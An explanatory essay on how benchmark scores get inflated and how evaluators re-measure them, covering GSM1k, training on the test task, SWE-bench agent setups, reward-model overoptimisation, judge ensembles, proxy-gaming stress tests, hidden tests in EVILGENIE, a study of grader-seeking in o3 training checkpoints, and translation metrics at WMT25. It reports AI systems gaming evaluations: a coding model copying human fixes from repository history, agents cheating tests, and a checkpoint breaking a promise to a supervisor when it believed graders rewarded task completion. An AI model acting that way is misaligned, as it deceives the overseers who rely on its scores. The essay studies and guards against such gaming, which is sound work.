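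Developers can also fit a model to GSM8K without training it on the test problems, either by training it on similar problems or by choosing the version that scores best. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a score gap between the two sets is equally consistent with memorisation, with the model having learned GSM8K's stylistic conventions, and with imperfect matching between the sets. It proposes checking whether a classifier can tell old problems from new ones using only superficial features. If the classifier does no better than chance, the matching worked, at least for those features.

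The leading models may have seen GSM8K too. Memorising an answer adds nothing to the score if the model could have solved the problem anyway, so a model that gets 93% of new problems right has little to gain from leaked ones. Zhang and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than leading developers having been more careful. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one model. Leaked questions therefore don't prove that a score is inflated. An inflated score also doesn't mean that a model is poor. Phi-2 lost about 6 points but still solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size.

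New questions only stay new for a while. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first and promised to release it by June 2025. Before then, they had to send the problems to outside companies to test those companies' models, so they held back a few unused problems in case the others leaked. Other researchers have written questions as small programs that produce different numbers each time. These programs can produce endless new questions, but they are all variations on the same problems, so a model that has learned the method for one variation will be prepared for the rest.

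### Giving every model the same preparation

New arithmetic problems can't measure how much a model has practised arithmetic problems in general, because that practice helps equally with old and new ones. Similarly, pupils in one American school district did as well on a parallel form of their test as on the official one, but much worse on tests of a different kind.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, deal with this by making sure that every model has practised. They studied 56 base models, which are models that have not yet been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The procedure has four steps:

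1. Test every model on the benchmark in the usual way.
2. Train every model further on the same practice material. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. Each model went through the material three times.
3. Test every model again, with the same questions and the same scoring rule.
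4. Compare older and newer models before and after the extra training, allowing for how much computing power went into each model originally.

For the last step they fitted this equation to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c) + \theta N + r$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used in the original training, and $r$ is the score from random guessing. Below a threshold $c$, models do no better than guessing, and above it their accuracy rises at a rate $\alpha$. The variable $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same computing power. The researchers chose that date because developers began at that time to report practices such as mixing instructions and question-answer pairs into the original training data.

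Before the extra training, newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. Afterwards, the gaps were small and no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved a lot, some of them from chance level, while the newer ones had improved little, as expected if they had already had similar training.

Models also moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21. In the MMLU ranking, the average was 4.8 places and the maximum 16. Before the adjustment, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 models, and the Pythia models, whose training data probably contained little that resembled the tests, did no better than guessing. After the adjustment, all three families performed about as well as expected from their computing power.

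To test the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of the older models on the practice material, going through it once instead of three times. The copies gained an advantage slightly larger than that of the newer models. When the researchers then trained both the originals and the copies further, the advantage disappeared. This shows that the method can remove an advantage that comes from practice, but not that it would preserve one that comes from something else. Heavy extra training could make all models alike and erase real differences too, though models with more computing power did stay ahead.

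A second experiment varied whether the models saw a list of answer options. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by checking which possible answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. Scored this way, newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, with the options listed, the newer models were well ahead. On MMLU, the newer models' lead vanished when the options were not listed. Memorised questions would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable.

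On a test of knowledge, skill at multiple choice inflates the score. The GSM8K result is harder to classify. A model that has practised hundreds of thousands of word problems is probably better at word problems, and someone who wants to use it for arithmetic without further training should prefer it. The adjusted ranking shows which model would be better if all of them had the same preparation. This is useful to someone who plans to train a base model further, as developers usually do. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as misconduct. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes everywhere then took it up.

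The researchers found similar results for 36 instruction and chat models and on five more benchmarks. All these models are now old, and the method is difficult to apply to today's leading models. It requires training each model on a large supply of suitable practice material, and companies often don't give outsiders enough access to do that.

### Agent software and other test conditions

Current models often work as agents, which take many steps and use tools. This adds a source of variation that ImageNet did not have. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software engineering tasks. In each task, a model receives a software project and a description of a problem, and it passes if the project's tests succeed after it edits the code. The model works through agent software, often called a scaffold, that gives it tools and returns the results.

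The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis of such choices by the research group Epoch AI. Changing only the agent software moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. Many of the increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than 1 point. If two models ran with different software, a lead of a few points could come entirely from the setup.

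Using the same software for every model makes the comparison more controlled, but not necessarily fair. If a model's developer trained it with one set of tools, it may do badly with another. Imagine that model A scores 70% with its own developer's software and 60% with a generic program, while model B scores 66% and 64%. A wins in the first setting and B in the second, which can happen without any gaming. The first comparison is more useful to a programmer who will use each model with its developer's software.

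Some differences come from faults in how a model is served. Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6, another open model, on a set of difficult science questions through 15 companies that offer access to it. The model scored around 80% through some companies and below 40% through others. The causes of such differences included empty or shortened responses and settings that the companies passed on incorrectly. A low score of this kind reflects the service rather than the model's ability, but customers of that service would still get the weaker performance.

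Changing the test conditions can also expose a shortcut. According to The Decoder, IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model, beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench. A developer then discovered that the test environment contained each project's full history, including changes made after the problem was reported. The model had been looking up the human programmers' solutions there. This is gaming in the sense used here, whether or not the company knew, because the method can't work on problems that no one has solved yet.

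Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a setup that prevents this by deleting all project history from after the problem was reported and blocking network access, since a model could otherwise find the solution online. But test conditions can also make scores too low. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the agent software, the test environment and the limits on how much text a model may process, and scores rose significantly. Because all three changed at once, the rise can't be attributed to any one of them, and it isn't evidence that the later scores were gamed.

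Omitted tasks are a smaller concern than faulty tasks that remain in the test. Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its systems, and OpenAI once reported results on only 477 of the 500. Excluding Epoch AI's 16 tasks would lower GPT-5 Mini's score only from 59.9% to 59.8%. But Epoch AI labels the benchmark "flawed" and has estimated that 5–10% of its tasks contain errors. That would be between 24 and 48 of the 484 tasks Epoch AI uses, while a one-point lead is only about five tasks. On a task whose tests wrongly reject good solutions, a model that has memorized the original fix may have an advantage over one that works out its own.

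When a score falls after test conditions change, the explanation depends on what the model had been using. If it was reading published solutions, the earlier score was inflated. If it was reading documentation that any programmer would consult, the new conditions are harder and perhaps less realistic. Removing internet access takes away both, so the size of the drop alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

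An evaluator could separate the two by including tasks whose solutions are not yet public:

| | With internet | Without internet | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with published solutions | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Tasks without published solutions | 70% | 67% | 3 points |

In this invented example, the model loses 3 points on tasks with no solutions to copy, presumably because it can no longer read documentation. If documentation is equally useful for both kinds of task, the other 9 points of the first drop come from finding solutions. An evaluator can confirm this by checking the agent's logs for the pages it opened. The evaluator could also use the logs to block only the pages that contain solutions, then rerun the test with the internet on. The model would still have everything that a programmer would legitimately use.

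## Experiments in which the true score is known

An evaluator can sometimes learn from an agent's logs why its score fell, but usually can't check whether a re-measurement is right, because nobody knows the models' true quality. The rates in the earlier Bayesian example, in which a grader confirms 90% of real leads and 20% of gamed ones, were assumed. To measure such rates, researchers need cases in which they already know what is real. Some build an artificial truth, some use problems with definite answers, and some have experts label examples by hand.

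### A model in place of people

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Testing how far those predictions hold up would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true ones. They used it to choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of those choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

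They optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model wrote n answers and they kept the one the proxy scored highest. In reinforcement learning, they used the proxy's scores to update the language model itself, step by step.

Both methods shift the answers away from those the original model would give. KL divergence measures the shift: it is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depends on the square root of this quantity, $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$:

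$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how much optimisation helps, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly further optimisation works against the gold score. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

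Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0.3 and the proxy score simply equals $d$. The original model scores 0 on both scales:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The gold score peaks at about 43 answers. Beyond that, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. If four developers had each used one of these settings, the developer with 60,000 answers would rank first by proxy score and last by gold score. Kendall's tau between the two rankings would be −0.67. If all four had stopped before 43 answers, the rankings would match, although every proxy score would still be too high. So how hard developers optimise can determine whether inflation changes the ranking or only the scores.

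Normally distributed noise alone can't produce this curve, because with such noise a higher proxy score would still mean a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better within the training data, the proxy may reward length far beyond the point where it helps.

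Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tried only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about what happens as models improve. They also calculated that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with fresh labels and a retrained proxy each time, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score if the coefficients stayed the same. This gain comes entirely from the $\beta$ term, so new labels would not remove the ordinary shortfall due to noise.

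The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve's typical error was half that of a simpler quadratic fit. The experiment again used a model in place of people, taking GPT-4's preferences as the truth.

The original curves left open how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the largest possible gain in gold score grows roughly as

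$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many draws improves only slowly as the number of draws grows, as with the winner's curse. Once K reaches about log M, further optimisation can't add to the gain, however much the proxy score rises.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and values of M from 600 to 300,000. When the labels had no noise, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. With the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fit almost as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

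In all these experiments, the gold model is a convenient substitute for the real true score. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out the gap between what the labels reward and what people want. Their proxies and gold model also shared an architecture, and may have shared mistakes that a person would have noticed.

### Reward models that fail together

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether averaging several reward models makes up for the weaknesses of a single one. The models they averaged differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting point and the order of its data. They trained five language models from scratch at each size and fine-tuned each one five times on each task, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

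The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when models from different starting points each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Optimising against one of them worsened these disagreements. Re-scoring the chosen answers with a model from another starting point could therefore expose part of the inflation in their scores. A model from the same starting point tended to overrate those answers too.

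Ensembles did help. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, a larger evaluator rated the answers chosen by a single reward model above ordinary answers 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble of five with the same starting point and 90% for an ensemble of five with different starting points. However, that evaluator had learned from the same human preferences as the reward models. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those preferences, they found more cases in which heavier reinforcement learning made the answers worse, including some that the first evaluator had scored as gains.

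Some failures affected every member of the ensemble. In a dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data. After training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the original text. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer errors. Re-scoring these outputs with any one member of the ensemble would still have shown the gain.

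Using different companies' models may not solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on GSM8K arithmetic problems, with the average verdict of four models from different families as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, which made the panel less independent, but the other three stayed fixed and did not prevent the decline.

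The theory explains both the help and its limits. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains carry over to the gold score if the proxy is close enough to it on the original model's answers. Averaging brings the proxy closer by cancelling errors that differ between its members. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much cancelling to expect. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

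$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 1.8, and no number of such judges is worth more than 2.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If three judges each give an answer 8 points, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 6 with every judge 2 points too generous. The judges agree perfectly in both cases, so only outside evidence about quality, such as a human rating, can distinguish them.

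Outside evidence also has errors. If the human rating is 2 points too low, the result again looks the same as if all three judges were 2 points too generous. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, such as a program that verifies answers and a separate judge. Noise in only one of them then drops out of the estimated shared error.

### One training run, two verdicts

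Arithmetic seems to offer a firmer truth, because each problem has one correct answer. But a program still has to find the final answer in the model's text. In a small 2026 experiment, a model with half a billion parameters practised on 100 GSM8K problems under different rewards. The instructions asked for the final answer inside special tags. These are the results before and after training:

| What the training rewarded | Answers with the tags | Correct last number |
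|---|---|---|
| Using the tags | 43.8% → 100% | 22.8% → 2.5% |
| The correct number anywhere in the text | 39.0% → 6.2% | 25.8% → 33.5% |
| Both | 39.0% → 83.8% | 25.8% → 32.5% |

Someone who looked only at the tags would call the top run a complete success, even though the model had almost lost its ability to solve the problems. This is the simplest form of gaming, and a second measurement reveals it immediately.

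Another run, in which training rewarded a correct last number, is harder to judge. When the model chose its words at random according to their probabilities, its accuracy rose from 26.5% to 32.5%. When it always chose the most probable next word and a language model graded the answers, its accuracy fell from 46% to 32%. The change of grader probably matters little, since the untrained model also scored about 44% under the last-number rule when it chose the most probable words. Training may have improved the model's typical answers but worsened those it gives when it always chooses the most probable word, in which case both results are correct, each for a different way of using the model.

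The fall may also be luck. It amounts to 7 of 50 problems, and each reward was tested in only one run. Another random seed could produce a different ranking of the rewards. The collapse in the tags-only run is much more convincing, because it was nearly complete after 20 steps and the run never recovered.

In a third case, most of the apparent learning was a change in formatting. Under a rule that accepted only tagged answers, accuracy rose from 10% to 27%, but the share of answers with tags also rose, from 41.7% to 89%. Among tagged answers, accuracy rose only from about 24% to 30%.

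### Changing the format and the content

An evaluator can look for this kind of problem without waiting for a second benchmark, by editing a model's answers and scoring them again with the same judge. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make two kinds of edit. Format edits turn paragraphs into bullet points or remove headings while keeping the meaning. Content edits paraphrase the text or extract its key points while keeping the layout. If $J(y)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$, and $T$ is an edit, then

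$$\Delta_{\text{format}} = E[J(y) - J(T_{\text{format}}(y))] \qquad \Delta_{\text{content}} = E[J(y) - J(T_{\text{content}}(y))]$$

$$G(y) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}} + \epsilon}$$

Each average covers five edits, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The test flags an answer as gamed when $G$ exceeds a threshold, usually 0.6. If an answer loses 0.6 points when its format changes and 0.2 when its content changes, $G$ is 0.75, so the test flags it. In reinforcement learning with games or simulated robots, the equivalent edits change features such as the simulated physics.

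The definition of $G$ has some problems. Akter and colleagues state that $G$ lies between 0 and 1, but one of their examples has a format effect of 0.31 and a content effect of −0.12, which gives about 1.6. Paraphrasing is also an odd way to change content, because their automatic checks require each edit to preserve the meaning. A fair judge should hardly react to a paraphrase, so even an honest answer could have a small content effect.

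To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the flags with experts' labels. Precision here is the share of flags that the experts agreed with, and recall is the share of gamed cases that the system caught:

| Cases and detectors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 2,156 episodes | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Language models, headline result | 74.2% | 78.6% |
| Language models, full system in the comparison of components | 71.7% | 75.2% |
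| The same system without the stress test | 68.1% | 70.8% |

The reinforcement learning figures are weak evidence about the stress test because they come from six other detectors, which look for signs such as a widening gap between the reward and the true objective. The same two figures appear in Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, which contains no stress test. The headline result for language models is identical to the result for summaries with GPT-4 as judge. It comes from a combined system that, besides running the stress test, tracks agreement with human scores and checks the model's reasoning. The bottom two rows best show what the stress test adds, which is roughly 4 points on each measure.

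False alarms matter as much as recall. The system flagged 6.2% of honest answers, and 18.3% when an edit had failed the checks on its meaning. Experts considered about 17% of the answers gamed. At that rate, 1,000 answers would include about 171 gamed ones. The system would flag about 134 of them and wrongly flag about 51 honest answers, so 72% of its flags would be right. If only 2% of answers were gamed, it would catch about 16 gamed answers and wrongly flag about 61 honest ones, so about four in five flags would be false.

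The stress test also detects gaming only when it depends on features that the edits change. Akter and colleagues built three sets of examples of gaming that doesn't involve format: confident fabrication, flattering agreement and made-up citations. The stress test caught 11.7% to 18.3% of these, compared with 76.4% of format gaming. Tracking how well the judge agreed with human scores caught 67% to 71%.

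These rates can replace the assumed ones in the Bayesian calculation. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that an answer exploits the judge's formatting preferences. With a false alarm rate of 6.2%, the probability falls to 20% if the stress test doesn't flag the answer. If the evaluator instead suspects confident invention, the same result lowers the probability only from 50% to 48%.

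### Hidden tests and a judge that reads the code

Coding agents sometimes pass a benchmark's tests without solving its problems. A common safeguard is to hide some tests, on the theory that only a real solution will pass them. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) checked this in *EVILGENIE*, using 154 hard programming-contest problems and coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and reviewed suspicious submissions by hand.

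Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven clearly cheated, and three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs. The other four (29%) were honest attempts and therefore false alarms. Three of these were correct but too slow, and one missed an unusual case.

The hidden tests also missed three of Claude Code's shortcuts, which passed every test because the hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps. In other cases an agent tried to cheat and failed even the visible tests, so comparing visible with hidden results could not reveal the cheating. Hidden tests may still be an easy first filter. When a problem's tests were sound, no incorrect solution that relied on clear cheating passed all of them.

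Language models that read the problem and the submitted code did better. GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the problems with sound tests and missed no known case. GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors on those problems. Unlike running more tests, reading the code can reveal a shortcut that produces the right output.

But the evidence for the judge is limited. The data contained only 12 true cases, too few to rank the better judges. People reviewed mainly the submissions that some automatic check had flagged, so a trick that got past every check would not count as a miss. On the few problems with faulty or overly strict tests, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two cases. Contest solutions are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers found judges much less reliable on SWE-bench, where the code is longer and the aims are less clear.

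### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reading an answer doesn't always reveal why a model gave it. A model may write the same good code because the user wants it or because it has learned that graders reward it. The difference matters when the user wants one thing and graders reward another. In one test, a model from late in a training run answered 4 when researchers asked it for a random odd number and a stray note suggested that a grader rewarded even ones.

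In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by changing what the model believed about its grader. They left the grader itself unchanged and trained the model further on invented articles, papers and textbook passages. A note in the prompt would have been simpler, but models can doubt claims made there.

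One belief would not be enough to show why the model's behavior changed. Suppose the documents state that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, and the model starts to use more of them. It may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like them, which the researchers call belief transfer, or it may use them more just because the documents mentioned them often.

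To rule out these explanations, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader wants comprehensions and the developer wants ordinary loops. For the other copy, they stated the reverse. Both copies read about both styles, and the developer's wishes always opposed the grader's. The measure is the difference in how often the copies use comprehensions:

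$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader wants them, developer doesn't}) - \text{rate}(\text{developer wants them, grader doesn't})$$

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, one that always follows the developer has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0. Other versions replaced the developer with the user or a fictional EU regulation.

The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards, had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched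 Redwood's impression that it had learned the behaviour less deeply.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late stages. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed small and fairly flat. The training apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

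The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. At the late stage, whether it kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or completed tasks, but this belief made little difference at the early stage. These results come from one training run, and safety training might change them.

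Replacing the grader may therefore not be enough when re-measuring a model. If the model adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the new grader will reward, it can do well on both measurements for the same reason. An audit of such a model is more informative when neither its training nor the test reveals what the auditor is looking for.

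## Machine translation: automatic scores against human judgement

Machine translation provides the best-documented cases of a changed grader outside the laboratory. Researchers can score translations with dozens of programs, called metrics, that work in quite different ways. At the yearly WMT contest, people, often professional translators, also judge the competing systems, so anyone can check what happened to a system's lead when human judgement replaced the metrics.

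### How metrics score a translation

The oldest metrics still in use compare a translation with a reference, usually a translation by a person. BLEU counts shared sequences of one to four words. If $p_n$ is the share of the translation's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is a penalty for translations that are shorter than the reference. chrF does something similar with short strings of characters, so a wrong word ending costs less. Both measure wording, not meaning. Suppose the reference is "The meeting starts at noon". The mistranslation "The meeting starts at nine" shares four of its five words with the reference, while the correct "The session begins at midday" shares only two.

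Trained metrics, such as the COMET and MetricX families, are neural networks trained on human ratings of earlier translations to predict the rating a person would give. They handle paraphrase much better. Some, such as CometKiwi, need only the original text and the translation. Scoring without a reference is called quality estimation. More recently, researchers have asked general-purpose language models to grade translations.

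### Letting a metric choose the translation

A translation system can randomly generate many candidate translations and use a metric to choose among them. Ordinary "greedy" decoding instead produces one translation by picking the most probable next word at each step.

With quality-estimation reranking, the metric scores each candidate against the original text and the system keeps the best one. This is the best-of-n sampling from the reward model experiments, with a translation metric as the proxy. Minimum Bayes risk decoding adapts the idea to metrics that need a reference. The system has no human translation to compare with, so it uses its own candidates as stand-ins. It scores each candidate against all the others and keeps the one with the best average:

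$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{y' \neq y} u(y, y')$$

Here $u(y, y')$ is the metric's score for candidate $y$ when $y'$ is the reference. Suppose there are three candidates, where A and B score 0.9 against each other, A and C score 0.5, and B and C score 0.4. The averages are 0.70 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.45 for C, so A is chosen. Choosing the highest average works well when the candidates make different mistakes, because a mistake then tends to lower a candidate's score against the others. But if A and B contain the same invented detail and C is accurate, C still comes last.

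### Better scores without better translations

For years, researchers who selected translations with one metric evaluated them with another, on the assumption that this avoided bias. At Google, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested that assumption. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro produce 128 candidates for each passage, selected among them with many different metrics, and scored the results with all the metrics. These are some of the averages over 14 language pairs. Lower is better for MetricX and higher is better for the rest:

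| How the system chose | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| Selection by MetricX | 0.656 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| Selection by XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| Selection by chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

Each metric gave its best score to the translations it had helped select, as expected. But selecting with MetricX also raised the score on XCOMET-XXL, a different trained metric, by 3.2 points. That is about two fifths of the 7.6 points gained by selecting with XCOMET-XXL itself, and an evaluator could easily have mistaken it for real improvement.

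Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. They generally did not find the translations selected by a single metric better than the greedy ones, and in some cases, including MetricX selections from Chinese into English, they found them significantly worse. Fluency often improved, but accuracy usually suffered. In one source text, a seller had not yet sent a parcel but would send it that afternoon. The translation selected by MetricX was fluent, but in it the seller did not have the item in stock. The MetricX score, where lower is better, improved from 0.659 to 0.259, and XCOMET-XXL gave the sentence a perfect score.

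A gain can carry over to a second metric without being real, because metrics can share errors. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL were both trained on human ratings of earlier translations and seem to overrate some of the same things, so the second metric would probably have shown the gain whether or not the translations had improved.

The large improvement in MetricX and the large fall in chrF, from 57.2 to 50.3, were both misleading. The fall in chrF suggests that selection by MetricX seriously damaged the translations, but their human ratings were mostly close to those for greedy decoding. chrF penalises any change of wording, even a good one. In this study, its rank correlation with the human ratings was only about 0.04 for both Chinese into English and English into German, compared with 0.25 and 0.07 for MetricX.

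Selecting with several metrics at once did help. The most successful method ranked the candidates by each metric, including word-overlap metrics, and chose the one with the best average rank. Human raters found its translations significantly better than the greedy ones. MetricX gave this method a score of about 1, much worse than the 0.656 for selection by MetricX alone, so ranking the two methods by MetricX would have put the better one second. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the metrics have different biases, which partly cancel out. In the parcel example, COMET22 and a version of CometKiwi both scored the false sentence lower than the greedy translation.

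Only one rater judged each translation, and the study used only one translation model, which is now old. Earlier studies found that people did prefer translations selected by a metric. Kovacs and colleagues think this may be because older systems wrote less fluently, so the gain in fluency used to outweigh the loss in accuracy. If so, the same selection method could have been an improvement in 2022 and mostly gaming in 2024, even though the metric hadn't changed.

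Pombal and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for the general problem of developers building a system and evaluating it with the same metric or a related one.

### WMT25, pair by pair

The WMT25 organisers tried to guard against interference by averaging five metrics from three families. The language models GPT-4.1 and Command A graded the translations without a reference, the trained metrics MetricX-24 and XCOMET-XL used one, and CometKiwi-XL provided quality estimation. The organisers hoped the families would fail in different ways. For example, a poor reference should mislead only the metrics that use references.

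Although the five metrics came from different families, Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained on scores from systems closely related to at least three of them. Its developers used XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of one of the five metrics, and DeepSeek V3 with a grading method called GEMBA. The two language models that scored translations for the automatic ranking also used a version of GEMBA. Kocmi and colleagues note that they had included GEMBA partly to reduce bias, and that some contestants then used it as a reward in training.

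In the human ranking, Shy-hunyuan-MT's fall varied a great deal between language pairs. In each of the following pairs, it had come first automatically. The rank is a range where the system wasn't clearly different from its neighbours, and it counts the human translation as a contestant where there was one:

| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT's human rank | Its human score | Best system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
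| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a strong system. Among openly available systems of up to 20 billion parameters, it won in 10 language pairs. Training on metrics exaggerated its lead, but nothing here shows that the training made its translations worse.

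Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall in the human evaluation, reached the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs. It ran with step-by-step reasoning switched on, and the organisers don't know how much that helped. Unlike Shy-hunyuan-MT, Claude 4 ranked higher with human judges than on automatic scores. From English into Russian, 11 of the other 17 systems that people judged had better automatic scores than Claude 4, yet its human rank was between third and fifth. When some developers tune their systems for the metrics, systems that weren't tuned this way fall in the automatic ranking without having become worse.

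Overall agreement between the two rankings also depended on the language pair. With human translations excluded, Kendall's tau across the 18 judged systems was about 0.67 from Czech into Ukrainian and 0.48 from English into Japanese. For Egyptian Arabic it was −0.20, meaning the two rankings disagreed on more pairs of systems than they agreed on.

These figures would probably be higher if they covered every contestant, because the organisers used the automatic scores to choose which systems people would judge. For each language pair, they took the eight highest-scoring small open systems, then filled the remaining places with the highest-scoring of the others. Systems that weren't selected kept their automatic rank as their official rank. Human judges could therefore identify overrated systems, but never saw good ones that the metrics had badly underrated.

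### Fluent text in the wrong language

The Egyptian Arabic result is probably due more to dialect than to gaming. Many systems translated into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, instead of the Egyptian dialect. Kocmi and colleagues point out that quality-estimation metrics would likely fail to detect this, since most aren't given the target language. The two language models were given it, but that didn't correct the ranking.

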